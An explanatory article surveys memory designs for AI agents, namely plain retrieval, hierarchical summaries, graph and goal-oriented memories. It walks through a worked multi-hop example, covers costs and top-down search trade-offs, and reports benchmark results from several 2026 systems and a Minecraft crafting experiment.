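# Hierarchical and Graph-Structured Memory for AI Agents: Designs, Results and Costs

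## What an AI agent's memory is, and what it means to give it structure

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using records of what happened before and tools such as web search or a code runner. The agent's memory holds those records outside the model, in files, databases or search indexes that the surrounding software writes to while the agent works and searches later. What the model learned in training is stored in its internal numbers, which stay fixed afterward, while the memory can change with every conversation.

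Agents need such a store because the model itself carries nothing over from one request to the next. If an earlier remark matters, the software has to put it into the prompt again, and the prompt has to fit the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Window sizes and prices are both given in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, explain the purpose of an outside store by comparing it to a shopping list. The list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising it on paper, without enlarging anyone's memory. Likewise, an agent with a good store only has to recognise the relevant fact among the few that the software puts in the prompt.

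### Why agents do not simply reread everything

An agent with a short history needs no memory store, because the software can paste the whole transcript into every prompt. Context windows are now large enough to make this practical for quite long histories too. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* accepts a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000, of which the prompt can fill 922,000. Either model can take in several long novels at once. An agent that reads web pages and log files all day can still overflow such a window, but for many agents price and accuracy become problems well before the window is full.

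Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists an input price of $8 per million tokens for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest models on sale. At that price, one question on top of a 100,000-token history costs 80 cents in input alone. The total cost grows faster than the conversation, because every turn resends all the earlier turns. A conversation of 400 turns at 500 tokens each contains 200,000 tokens of text, but resending the transcript every turn uses about 40 million input tokens, which cost about $320. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, a discount on text they have recently processed. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cached rate of $0.40 per million, the input for the same conversation costs less than $20.

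Even with caching, a memory store can be cheaper than sending the full history with every question. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, used a small model to extract facts from histories of about 100,000 tokens. Extraction had a one-time cost of 4.35 cents per history, and each question then cost about 0.13 cents, compared with 2.93 cents for sending the full history at the undiscounted price. With the caching discount, the store became cheaper after about ten questions, though the full history gave more correct answers on two of their three tests. In the 400-turn conversations of *Total Recall at What Cost?* (2026), the full transcript cost up to 12.7 times as much as a memory system that had broken even. But one system, Hindsight, never broke even on some workloads, and it cost up to 3.3 times as much as the transcript when messages were short.

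Accuracy is the other problem. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation, *Context windows*, that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect that engineers call context rot. The size of the effect varies widely between models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points, but three large Llama models lost more than 25 points and one model lost nothing. Long searches expose a different weakness. The four flagship models in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) gave up, or gave unsure and wrong answers, long before their windows were full.

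Competing statements may harm a model's recall more than the length of its context does. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text and asked small open models for the code. When the other text was neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the model tested at the greatest lengths still answered correctly 96 to 100 percent of the time. When the other text consisted of statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy at 8,000 tokens and beyond fell to between 11 and 21 percent. Most of the drop came from the conflicting codes for the river, and statements about other nouns had little effect. These models are tiny by current standards and the task is artificial, so frontier models may well do better. The result still matters for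 agent memory, because a long history contains many statements that later ones have replaced.

### Plain retrieval, step by step

The simplest kind of store keeps the raw history and searches it. This is plain retrieval, which many papers call naive RAG (retrieval-augmented generation). *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes any memory system with three functions. Ingestion turns the history H into a store, M = I(H). Retrieval takes a question q and picks records from the store, C = R(q, M). Generation produces an answer from the question and those records, ŷ = G(q, C). Ingestion is the write path, and retrieval and generation make up the read path. Many systems also manage the store by correcting or deleting old records, so *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) treats memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Plain retrieval has no managing step, so records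 stay in the store as they were written.

To write to memory, the software first cuts the history into chunks, passages short enough to fetch one at a time. He and colleagues merge short turns until a chunk reaches about 1,024 characters, repeat the last turn of each chunk at the start of the next, never let a chunk run across two sessions, and put the session's date at the top. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) uses chunks of three turns, with the speakers' names and the times. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,536 of them in Yuan and colleagues' set-up) that is close to the lists for texts of similar meaning. The software usually builds a keyword index as well. No language model has to read or rewrite anything at this stage, so writing takes very little compute.

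The read path starts when a question arrives. The software embeds the question with the same model and compares the result with every chunk, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q and d are the embedding vectors of the question and the chunk. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other.

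Keyword search scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight, adds less for each repetition of a word, and penalizes long chunks, which would otherwise score higher just because they contain more words. BM25 can find a chunk with the exact name in the question that embedding search might miss, but it misses chunks that make the same point in other words.

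Many systems therefore run both. Yuan and colleagues' hybrid version pools the ten best chunks from each method and has a language model pick the best five. In work by He and colleagues, the same job is done by a reranker, a small model that scores each chunk against the question. The software then pastes the selected chunks into the prompt of the reader model, the language model that answers the question from them. Papers call the number of selected chunks k, so "top 5" and "k = 5" mean the same thing.

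### A question that plain retrieval can miss

Suppose a user talks to an assistant over several months. In session 1, the user mentions that Maria leads project Atlas. In session 2, the user mentions that Atlas depends on the supplier Norcem. In session 3, the user says that Tomas, who works in Porto, has taken over Atlas from Maria. Later the user asks, "In which city does the person now responsible for the project that depends on Norcem work?"

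The answer is Porto. Finding it takes three steps: from Norcem to Atlas, from Atlas to its current leader, and from that leader to a city. A question like this, whose answer requires joining facts from several records, is called a multi-hop question.

The top five results would include all three records if the store held nothing else, but a real store also holds hundreds of chunks about other projects, people and cities, and some of these may rank higher. The Norcem record is easily retrieved because it shares a rare name with the question. The Maria record has a fair chance, since leading a project is close in meaning to being responsible for one. The Tomas record is much less likely to be retrieved, because it does not mention Norcem, and Atlas, the word that links it to the other two records, does not appear in the question. Without it, the reader model has the project but an out-of-date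 leader. It may reply that Maria's place of work is unknown or, worse, give a city for Maria that it found in another chunk.

Plain retrieval fails mainly through misses of this kind. Yuan and colleagues tested it on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, by fetching the five chunks with the highest cosine similarity to each question. The search did not fetch enough information to answer 15.8 percent of the questions. The model had a relevant chunk and still answered wrong on only 5.4 percent. On average, about one in four of the fetched chunks was relevant.

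Two simple fixes are to fetch more chunks or to search twice. In He and colleagues' two-round version, the model checks whether the first batch of chunks is sufficient and, if not, writes a follow-up query. After reading that Atlas depends on Norcem, the model could search for the leader of Atlas and find Tomas. The prompt would then contain conflicting records, one naming Maria as leader and one naming Tomas. This kind of conflict hurt Liu's small models most. Here the words "taken over from Maria" show that Tomas is the current leader. If the user had only said in session 3 that Tomas leads Atlas, the model would have to rely on the session dates.

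### Four ways to add structure

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey, divides memory stores into linear stores, which keep records in order; vector stores, which keep embeddings; and structured stores, which keep records in predefined relationships. A memory is flat if there are no links or levels between its records. Giving it structure means working out how the records relate, usually when they are written, so that a search can use those relations and does not have to rely on similarity to the question. Designers do this in four main ways, which they often combine.

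A hierarchical memory has levels, with higher levels summarising or labelling groups of records below them. A summary of everything about Atlas might mention Norcem, the handover and Tomas together. A search for Norcem would then find the summary first and move down to the detailed records under it, which is called top-down retrieval. This depends on good summaries, because if the summary leaves out Norcem, the search may never open the right group.

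Graph memory stores items as nodes and joins them with edges. The software turns the sessions into triples, which are facts in the form of subject, relation and object, such as "Atlas, depends on, Norcem", "Tomas, leads, Atlas" and "Tomas, works in, Porto". Each person, project, company and city gets its own node. A search can start at Norcem, the one name the question supplies, and follow the edges through Atlas and Tomas to Porto, even though the record about Porto looks nothing like the question. The software must delete the old triple "Maria, leads, Atlas" or give it an end date, or the search will reach both Maria and Tomas. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the graph as the general case, with a plain transcript as a chain-shaped graph and a store of embeddings as a graph with an edge between every pair of records, weighted by similarity. On this view,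 graph memory adds a choice of which edges are meaningful.

Another approach divides the store into types of memory from psychology: episodic memory for events, semantic memory for facts and procedural memory for know-how. The agent would store the handover in session 3 as an event and "Tomas leads Atlas" as a fact. To answer a question about who leads Atlas now, it could search only the facts.

The last way is to use a fixed vocabulary. An ontology is an agreed list of the kinds of things and relations a store may contain, with rules about them. An ontology for this example might allow persons, projects, suppliers and cities, and the relations "leads", "depends on" and "works in". Whether users say that Tomas runs Atlas, heads it or has taken it over, the store records "leads", so a single search finds every version. A rule that a project has one leader at a time would also let the software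 catch the clash between Maria and Tomas as soon as session 3 arrives. But somebody has to write the vocabulary, and revise it when users start talking about things it doesn't cover.

All of this shifts work to when memories are stored, before the questions are known. If that step drops or garbles a detail, no search of the store will recover it. Plain retrieval keeps every word and takes almost no work to build, so it is the natural baseline for more elaborate systems. He et al. found that designers had mostly compared new memory systems with other memory systems, often leaving out plain retrieval.

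### How researchers test agent memory

Much of the evidence comes from four tests. LoCoMo has nearly 2,000 questions about ten long conversations, each about 600 turns long and spread over many sessions. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 50 chat sessions, only a few of which contain the information needed to answer it. MuSiQue has multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several documents. In ALFWorld, an agent uses text commands to do household tasks in a simulated home, such as finding an object and putting it in the right place.

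Neither conversation test is long by current standards. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit counted about 16,000 tokens in the average LoCoMo conversation and 101,600 in the average LongMemEval history, so a million-token window can hold either one. The scores are therefore weak evidence about histories too long for the window.

A language model usually grades the conversation tests by comparing the agent's answer with the correct one. The older measure, F1, scores from 0 to 100 how far the words of the two answers overlap, so a correct answer loses points for using different words. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, hybrid search beat keyword search by 20 points of graded accuracy but by only about 5 points of F1. Model graders also make mistakes. When He and colleagues checked their grader against human judgments, the two agreed on 95.1 percent of LongMemEval answers. An error rate of around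 one in twenty matters little when two designs are 20 points apart, but it could by itself produce a gap of two or three points.

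## Memory in layers: building summaries and searching from the top down

The summaries or labels in a layered memory let the software open a few promising groups of records and skip the rest. Whether this beats searching all the records depends on what the summaries or labels contain and how often the software opens the right group.

### Storage tiers and levels of abstraction

Researchers use "hierarchical memory" for two designs. The older one comes from operating systems, which let a program use more memory than the machine has by moving data between fast memory and disk. *MemGPT* (2023) applied this to language models. The context window serves as the fast memory and holds the instructions, recent messages and any currently relevant records, while a searchable database serves as the disk and holds every past message. The model moves text between the two by calling functions, such as one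 that searches the database and one that adds a note to a block of text included in every prompt.

These are tiers of storage, which differ in how easily the model can get at a text, whereas levels of abstraction differ in how much detail the texts contain. A tier would hold the Atlas records word for word in cheaper storage, while a level of abstraction would add a new, shorter text above them, such as "Atlas has a new leader and depends on one supplier". *HiMem* (2026) uses this distinction to contrast MemGPT's hierarchy with its own, which runs from concrete events to abstract knowledge. One system can have both. According to *Context Cartography* (2026), Letta (formerly MemGPT) keeps core blocks in every prompt, condenses older messages as it archives them, and reorganises the archive into levels in the background.

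*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* warns that once the software in a tiered memory system has archived a fact, the model may never search for it, because nothing in the prompt shows that the fact exists. No error message appears when this happens. Levels can reduce this problem, because a short summary that stays in the prompt would show the model that there is something to look for.

### Three operators

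*Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) describes layered memories with three operators. Extraction (α) turns raw data into units such as chunks, facts or events. Coarsening (C) uses a grouping rule π to decide which units belong together and a representative function ρ to produce one text for each group. Applying coarsening again to these texts produces a smaller level above them. Traversal (τ) takes the finished structure, a question and a token budget, and returns the units that go into the prompt. Talebirad and colleagues fit eleven existing systems into this scheme, including several that organise the steps of an agent's own work.

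In the Atlas example, extraction might yield three units: Maria leads Atlas, Atlas depends on Norcem, and Tomas, who works in Porto, has taken over Atlas from Maria. The grouping rule puts them together. Their representative could be a label, "Project Atlas", or a summary, "Tomas, based in Porto, now leads Atlas, which depends on Norcem". Of two well-known systems, one uses labels and the other uses summaries.

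*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) builds layers of summaries from long documents. It cuts each document into chunks of about 100 tokens, embeds them, and groups those with similar embeddings. To decide how many groups to make, it uses a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra groups. A chunk can belong to more than one group, which suits a passage about two topics. A language model summarises each group, then RAPTOR embeds and groups the summaries, repeating the cycle until there is nothing useful left to group.

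*H-MEM* (Sun and Zeng, 2025) organizes memories with labels. After each exchange with the user, a language model writes entries at four levels: a broad domain, a category, a "memory trace" of keywords, and an episode that holds the full context, the time and a profile of the user. For the handover of Atlas, these might be "Work", "Projects", "Atlas, new leader, Tomas" and the exchange itself. Each entry in the upper three levels stores the index numbers of its children, so once the software has chosen a category, it searches only that category's traces.

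### What a summary loses

How much a representative preserves is a matter of degree, and Talebirad and colleagues call it self-sufficiency. The definition uses entropy, H, which measures in bits how uncertain something is before anyone sees it. A fact that could equally well have turned out eight ways has an entropy of 3 bits. For a group of records G with representative ρ(G), the self-sufficiency is

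SS = 1 − H(G | ρ(G)) / H(G)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the group that remains after reading the representative, and the denominator is the uncertainty before reading it. For example, a group of four unrelated facts of 3 bits each has 12 bits of uncertainty. A summary that preserves three of the facts leaves 3 bits of uncertainty, so its self-sufficiency is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. A label that names the topic but gives no information about the facts has a self-sufficiency of 0.

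Every round of coarsening loses information, because different sets of records can produce the same summary. "Tomas leads Atlas" is a fair summary whether Tomas works in Porto or in Oslo. Once a level has dropped the city, no level built from it can recover it. If V₀ is the set of original units and V₁, V₂ and so on are the levels above, then entropy falls at each level, H(V₀) > H(V₁) > H(V₂), and the information about any given question stays the same or shrinks.

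The proof assumes that the software computes each level from the one below by a fixed rule, without knowing the question. Real systems can break that assumption. *H-Mem+* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to H-MEM, notes that the ordering of the levels need not hold when a model writes each level from the original conversation. A category label might then preserve something that the keywords below it left out. Still, no level can contain more information about the conversation than the conversation itself.

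Language models also add false details to summaries. Annotators working for Sarthi and colleagues found minor hallucinations in about 4 percent of the RAPTOR summaries they checked, though these did not spread to higher levels or noticeably affect the answers. Talebirad and colleagues propose a practical score that would catch such errors. It measures how much better a language model predicts a group's text after reading the summary that represents it, so a false or vague summary scores badly. They have not yet tested whether the score predicts retrieval quality.

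### Searching all levels at once, or from the top down

If a summary is detailed enough to answer a question by itself, like the sentence about Tomas, Porto and Norcem, the software does not need to search down through the levels. It can compare the question with the nodes from every level together and put the best matches in the prompt, whether they are summaries or original chunks. RAPTOR works this way, and Sarthi and colleagues call it collapsed-tree search. The community summaries of GraphRAG, a system built on graphs of entities, are also detailed enough to answer some questions directly.

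The label "Project Atlas" contains no answers, so including it in the prompt would waste tokens. It is useful only for finding the records beneath it, which calls for top-down retrieval, the method H-MEM uses. A label can do this very well because choosing the right group of records takes far less information than the group contains. A text with a self-sufficiency near 0 may therefore still have everything the routing step needs.

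Talebirad and colleagues call this pairing the coarsening-traversal coupling. In their account, searching labels and records together wastes the search budget on uninformative text, while searching top-down through good summaries wastes it on opening groups the summaries already cover.

There is little evidence for the pairing. Sarthi and colleagues compared collapsed search with top-down search on the same trees, built from 20 documents in QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Collapsed search consistently did better. They think this is because it can choose a different mix of summaries and details for each question, while top-down search always takes the same share from each level. They tested only summaries, not labels. Talebirad and colleagues say there is still no controlled comparison that puts summaries and labels over the same groups and runs both searches on each.

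RAPTOR's summaries also brought only small gains in these tests. With the same embedding model and small reader model, adding the summary tree raised accuracy from 54.9 to 56.6 percent on QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, and F1 from 36.2 to 36.7 on QASPER.

### What a wrong branch costs

Top-down retrieval needs fewer comparisons than a flat search. Grouping 10,000 records by tens, then grouping those groups by tens, and so on, gives levels of 1,000, 100 and 10 nodes above the records. The software compares the question with the 10 top nodes and keeps the best three. It then compares the question with their 30 children and keeps the best three, does the same one level down, and finally compares the question with 30 records. The total is 10 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 100 comparisons, against 10,000 for a flat search.

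A top-down search can lose the correct record at each choice it makes. Suppose the three nodes the software keeps each time include the right one 95 percent of the time. The search makes three such choices before it reaches the records, so the correct record is still reachable in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 of cases, or 86 percent. In the other 14 percent, the correct record is not among the final 30, so no ranking of them can help.

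Fewer levels mean fewer chances to go wrong:

| Levels above the records | Comparisons | Correct record still reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat search) | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,030 | 95% |
| 2 | 160 | 90% |
| 3 | 100 | 86% |

In this example, the third level saves only 60 comparisons and lowers reachability by four points. The 95 percent figure is only an assumption, and the table favors shallow trees because the right node is harder to place in the top three of 1,000 than in the top three of 10. Even so, most of the saving generally comes from the first level or two.

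Top-down search fails more often on questions that need several records. The Norcem question needs the record about the supplier and the record about Tomas. If these are in different branches and the errors are independent, both are reachable only 74 percent of the time. Zeng and colleagues prove that if a node's similarity to the question is always within ε of the best similarity among the records beneath it, a top-down search finds a record whose similarity falls short of the best in the store by at most 2ε per level. This guarantee covers only one record, so the search can find the best match and still miss every other record the answer needs if those are under nodes it did not open.

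Top-down search also depends on sensible groups, because the software skips everything under a low-scoring node. If a remark about Atlas was filed under "Travel" because it came up while the user was booking a flight, the search will probably miss it. Talebirad and colleagues recommend keeping more branches, or searching all levels at once, when the groups are untidy.

The size of the groups matters as well. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory*, set a limit for their system, xMemory, with a result from information theory called Fano's inequality:

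p ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ n

Here p is the probability of picking the wrong candidate out of n, and I is how many bits of evidence the software has about which candidate is right. Memories of one person's conversations tend to be similar, so I is small. Hu and colleagues assumed 2 bits and wanted 85 percent of choices to be right, which allows at most 11.5 candidates. They rounded this to 12. In their tests a cap of 12 did best, with an F1 of 44.0, against 41.2 for a cap of 8, 42.8 for 10 and 42.1 for 14. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the formula is very sensitive to the assumed 2 bits. With 1.5 bits it would allow only 7 candidates, and with 3 bits it would allow 26.

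The benefit of making fewer comparisons depends on the size of the store. Comparing a question with 10,000 embeddings of 1,536 numbers takes about 15 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor does in milliseconds. The saving is real for stores of millions of records. Sun and Zeng consider a store with 100 categories per domain, 100 traces per category and 100 episodes per trace. A flat search makes a million comparisons per domain, while H-MEM makes one per domain plus 300 for each branch it keeps, or about 3,000 with ten branches. In their largest test, H-MEM's search took 80 milliseconds and an exhaustive search took 462. Few users would notice the difference, because the reader model usually takes longer to answer. The saving matters more when a language model has to read each candidate.

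H-MEM's accuracy is in doubt. Sun and Zeng reported that it beat five other approaches on LoCoMo with each of six small models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average F1 was 30.4, against 25.7 for A-Mem, a store of notes that a language model links together. When H-MEM's designers and four co-authors later ran it with a much stronger reader model, its F1 on answerable questions was 10.2, the lowest of eight systems, while giving the reader the whole conversation scored 37.9. H-MEM was the best of the eight at refusing unanswerable questions, as one would expect of a system that often finds nothing. Zeng and colleagues caution that the stored memories and reader settings also differed between the old and new runs, so the low score can't be attributed to routing alone.

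### Keeping the records within reach

Designers have three main remedies for lost details and wrong branches. The simplest is to keep more branches at each level. In the example of 10,000 records, keeping one branch takes 40 comparisons, keeping three takes 100 and keeping five takes 160, so extra branches add little computation as long as the software only compares embeddings.

Links from each summary to its sources let a system recover details that the summary leaves out. xMemory relies on them heavily. It divides the conversation into segments, each covering one event, and has a language model extract components from each segment. A component is a single fact, preference or change, and it keeps a pointer to its segment. xMemory then groups similar components. As new components arrive, it splits groups that have grown too large and merges single components into neighbouring groups, so earlier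 components can change groups. About 45 percent of components did so in the LoCoMo tests, and F1 fell from 44.0 to 38.6 when Hu and colleagues switched this regrouping off.

xMemory's search selects groups and components that match the question without repeating one another. It then follows the pointers and adds an original segment or message only if this makes the reader model less uncertain about its answer, which the software measures from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. In the Atlas case, a component might record only that Tomas leads Atlas. The pointer leads to the message that mentions Porto.

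Ablation tests, which remove one part of a system at a time, show where xMemory's gains come from. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, plain retrieval had an F1 of 36.5, and an ordinary similarity search over xMemory's store scored 40.8. Adding top-down selection of groups cut the tokens per question by an eighth but did not improve F1, which was 40.6. The complete system, which also expands into the original text, scored 44.0. More than half of the gain therefore came from storing small, separate facts. This comparison is closer than RAPTOR's to the controlled test that Talebirad and colleagues ask for, since it runs different searches over the same store, but all of the versions use the same kind of representative.

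Searching the original records in parallel helps when the software has taken a wrong branch. *HiGMem* (Cao, He and Tan, 2026) stores a conversation at two levels, as individual turns and as events that group them. Each event has a summary and a fact sheet with links to its turns. For each question, the software fetches the ten most similar events and the ten most similar turns. A language model uses the event summaries to pick more turns, then filters the combined set. A turn that matches the question directly can therefore be found even if its event is not. HiGMem passed about 8 turns per question to the reader model, against about 100 for A-Mem, and recovered nearly as much of the evidence (72 percent against 75). Removing the event level cut F1 from 49 to 39. HiGMem needs extra model calls, and it did worse than A-Mem on questions about dates.

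Zeng and colleagues, who also designed H-MEM, go further in H-Mem+ and in effect stop relying on top-down routing, since no step requires choosing a domain or category first. The software collects 50 episode summaries by embedding, 50 by rare words shared with the question, and 50 short passages of the original conversation by keywords. A small reranking model scores all of them against the question, and the original turns behind the best ten go into the prompt, up to a fixed length. In a test on 180 questions, removing the passages of original conversation lowered F1 by 4.9 points, and replacing the reranker with a simple formula for merging the rankings lowered it by 11.2. The paper does not test H-Mem+ without its summaries, so the contribution of the remaining hierarchy is unknown.

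### Letting the model find its way

In the systems described so far, fixed rules decide most of the search. A language model can instead move through the structure one step at a time, choosing each step based on what it has already found. This suits multi-hop questions such as the one about Norcem, where the model finds the next name to look up, Atlas, only in the first record it retrieves. More generally, Ji, Li and Hooi (2026) prove in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* that with two or more retrievals, a search that adapts to its results can do everything a search planned in advance can do, and some things a planned search cannot.

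Ji and colleagues' system, MRAgent, stores cues, tags and contents. Cues are keywords such as names. Contents are events and lasting facts, with topic summaries above the events. A tag is a short phrase that describes how a cue relates to a content, so "Atlas" might lead to the handover through the tag "change of leader". The model starts from the cues in the question, reads the tags attached to them and chooses which to follow. Because tags are short, it can reject most paths without reading the events they lead to. Each event it does open can supply new cues. In one of the researchers' examples, the model finds that one friend's video game tournament took place in July, then uses the month to find what another friend was doing at the time, which a search for the tournament would not have found.

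Ji and colleagues found that the stepwise search improved answers to multi-hop questions whichever version of the graph they used, and that the model took about three rounds on such questions. The ablation did not include multi-round search over plain chunks, so it does not separate the benefit of the graph from the benefit of repeated searching. Hard questions also take longer, and the graph keeps growing because MRAgent never merges or revises its memories.

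HORMA, described in *Organize then Retrieve* (Hsu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), stores an agent's memory in ordinary files and folders. One model manages the memory, saving the raw record of each step in a dated folder and writing short notes that refer back to it. Another model searches the memory with the commands a programmer would use to list a folder, search for a word or open a file, plus two extra commands for selecting a passage and stopping. To improve the manager's instructions, Hsu and colleagues compare how the agent does with the notes and with the full history. They use tasks it solves only with the full history to find what the notes left out, and tasks it solves only with the notes to find where the notes removed distractions. After four rounds, the manager had 63 written rules for keeping notes.

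Because HORMA's notes are separate from its search, Hsu and colleagues could run an ordinary embedding search over the same notes. The embedding search answered 37.8 percent of LoCoMo questions correctly, while the model that moved through the folders answered 51.6 percent. On LongMemEval the gap was wider, at 30.2 against 55.9 percent. This is the clearest evidence among these systems that navigation itself helps.

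Better search cannot make up for badly organised notes, though. When Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model, wrote the notes, having the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 search them barely improved the results. But after training on LoCoMo conversations, the same small model searched notes written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scored 58.0 percent on LongMemEval, slightly more than when Claude did both jobs. An agent's designer could reasonably pay for a strong model to write the memories and use a cheap one to search them.

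With context limited to 1,950 tokens, HORMA completed 56.7 percent of the household tasks in ALFWorld, nearly double the 29.1 percent of the best competing method. With 2,200 tokens, its lead shrank to 73.9 percent against 71.6 percent. Since 250 extra tokens removed most of the advantage, it may well vanish at ordinary limits, which are far larger now that current models have million-token windows.

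### What the 2026 systems report

All five systems have results on LoCoMo. The table gives each system's score, the score of the best alternative in the same paper, and the score of plain retrieval where the researchers tested it.

| System | Source | Reader model and measure | Score | Plain retrieval | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xMemory | Hu and colleagues | GPT-5 nano, F1 | 50.0 | 38.9 | 48.2 (Nemori, another layered memory) |
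| HiGMem | Cao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, F1 on single-record questions | 49 | not tested | 44 (whole conversation) |
| H-Mem+ | Zeng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, F1 on answerable questions | 60.0 | not tested | 50.9 (HiGMem) |
| MRAgent | Ji and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded accuracy | 88.3 | 61.1 | 78.6 (LangMem, a memory toolkit) |
| HORMA | Hsu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded accuracy | 51.6 | 34.8 | 55.9 (whole conversation) |

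Two of the five papers don't compare their systems with plain retrieval. On LoCoMo, where conversations are short enough to give the model in full, HORMA scored lower than that full-history baseline but used far fewer tokens. On LongMemEval, HORMA scored 55.9 percent and the full history 20.4. That baseline looks too weak to trust, because truncating the history raised its score to 34.1, and Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit found that the full history usually did better. On the same test, MRAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.0 percent, against 54.9 for its closest rival and 54.7 for plain retrieval.

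Scores from different rows are not comparable, even where the model and the measure match. Ji and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues both ran Mem0, which keeps a list of short facts, on LoCoMo with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it scored 69.0 percent in one paper and 43.4 percent in the other. Part of the gap comes from the questions, because Hsu and colleagues used three of the ten conversations and included unanswerable questions, on which Mem0 did badly. But on questions about time alone, Mem0 scored 54 percent in one paper and 28 percent in the other, so the set-ups must differ in other ways too. These gaps are larger than most of the gains in the table.

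## Memory organised by goals

The layered memories described so far group records by topic, which suits an agent that answers questions. An agent carrying out a task also needs to know what to do next and what that step requires. Some designers therefore build memories whose nodes are goals, such as "craft an iron pickaxe", with edges leading from each goal to its prerequisites. The software finds the agent's goal in the graph and follows the edges down to things the agent can get directly. In a looser version, the memory can have any structure, and the software uses the agent's current goal to choose which records to fetch.

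### From a diamond axe down to ore, furnace and fuel

In *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, Leung, Wang and Shen (2025) built a goal memory for Minecraft, a game in which players dig up raw materials and craft them into tools. Each node of their Goal-Oriented Graph (GoG) holds a goal's name, a short description, the tools and materials it requires (its preconditions) and what the player has after achieving it (its postconditions).

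Suppose the task is to craft a diamond axe, which requires diamonds and sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots and more sticks. Ingots come from smelting iron ore, which takes a furnace and fuel. The furnace requires cobblestone, mining the ore requires a stone pickaxe, and mining cobblestone requires a wooden pickaxe. The chain ends at chopping down a tree, which a player can do with bare hands.

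The software also adds up quantities on the way down. The axe recipe lists only two sticks, but each of the three pickaxes also takes two, so the agent needs eight. It needs 11 pieces of cobblestone, three for the stone pickaxe and eight for the furnace. When the language model Llama 3.2 Vision planned this task from the graph, its plan contained exactly these amounts. The same model made only three or four sticks and had to go back for more wood when it used GraphRAG's graph of entities or no retrieval.

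### Building the graph from a wiki

Leung, Wang and Shen built the graph from 514 pages of the Minecraft Wiki and 859 recipe files from the game. The software cuts these texts into chunks, and GPT-4o-mini extracts the goals from each chunk along with their preconditions, postconditions and subgoals.

Many goals turn up more than once, so the software then merges duplicates. For each new goal, it finds the existing goal whose name has the most similar embedding, then compares the embeddings of the two goals' preconditions and postconditions. If the names, preconditions and postconditions all have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, the software drops the new goal as a duplicate. If only the conditions match, it records the new name as an alias of the existing goal. For example, "craft planks" could become an alias of "make planks". Otherwise, the new goal becomes a new node.

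Finally, the software links goals across documents by matching one goal's preconditions with another's postconditions. "Craft an iron pickaxe" requires iron ingots and "smelt iron ingot" produces them, so the software adds an edge between the two goals, even if no page mentions both. The whole build costs two or three dollars in language model calls.

The finished graph had 703 nodes and 1,653 edges. Using the same sources and the same model, GraphRAG produced about 18 times as many nodes (12,388) and 11 times as many edges (18,347). GoG's graph is smaller partly because a goal combines several facts. In one example, a short passage on making a wooden pickaxe yields nine triples or five goals. It is also smaller because the extraction prompt is limited to goals a player can achieve, so the graph would be little use for a question about the game's places or characters.

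When a task arrives, the software retrieves the three goals whose names are most similar to it, and a language model picks one. The closest name was the right one for 97 percent of 660 reworded instructions. The software then collects the subgoals, skipping any goal it has already visited, because some recipes form loops. For example, a player can turn iron ingots into a block of iron and back again.

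### The Minecraft experiment

Leung, Wang and Shen tested every combination of method and model on 66 crafting tasks in seven groups, running each task 30 times. The language models were Llama 3.2 Vision (90 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (27 billion). Each run began with an empty inventory and a short instruction. The language model wrote a plan, and STEVE-1, a model that turns short instructions into keyboard and mouse actions, carried it out. If a step failed because an item was missing, the language model planned again. The limit on a run ranged from 2,400 game steps for the wooden items to 36,000 for the hardest groups.

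GoG was compared with three baselines: the language model with a few example plans and no retrieval, GraphRAG, and a graph of items and their ingredients. The ingredient graph was modelled on Optimus-1, an earlier Minecraft agent, and built only from the recipe files. The table gives success rates in percent, with Llama first and Gemma second.

| Task group (number of tasks) | No retrieval | GraphRAG | Recipe graph | GoG |
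|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood (10) | 83.7 / 88.7 | 80.0 / 91.0 | 93.7 / 95.7 | 95.7 / 93.3 |
| Stone (9) | 57.4 / 47.4 | 37.8 / 47.8 | 46.7 / 71.1 | 80.0 / 69.6 |
| Iron (16) | 19.8 / 15.9 | 19.4 / 11.6 | 54.4 / 56.7 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
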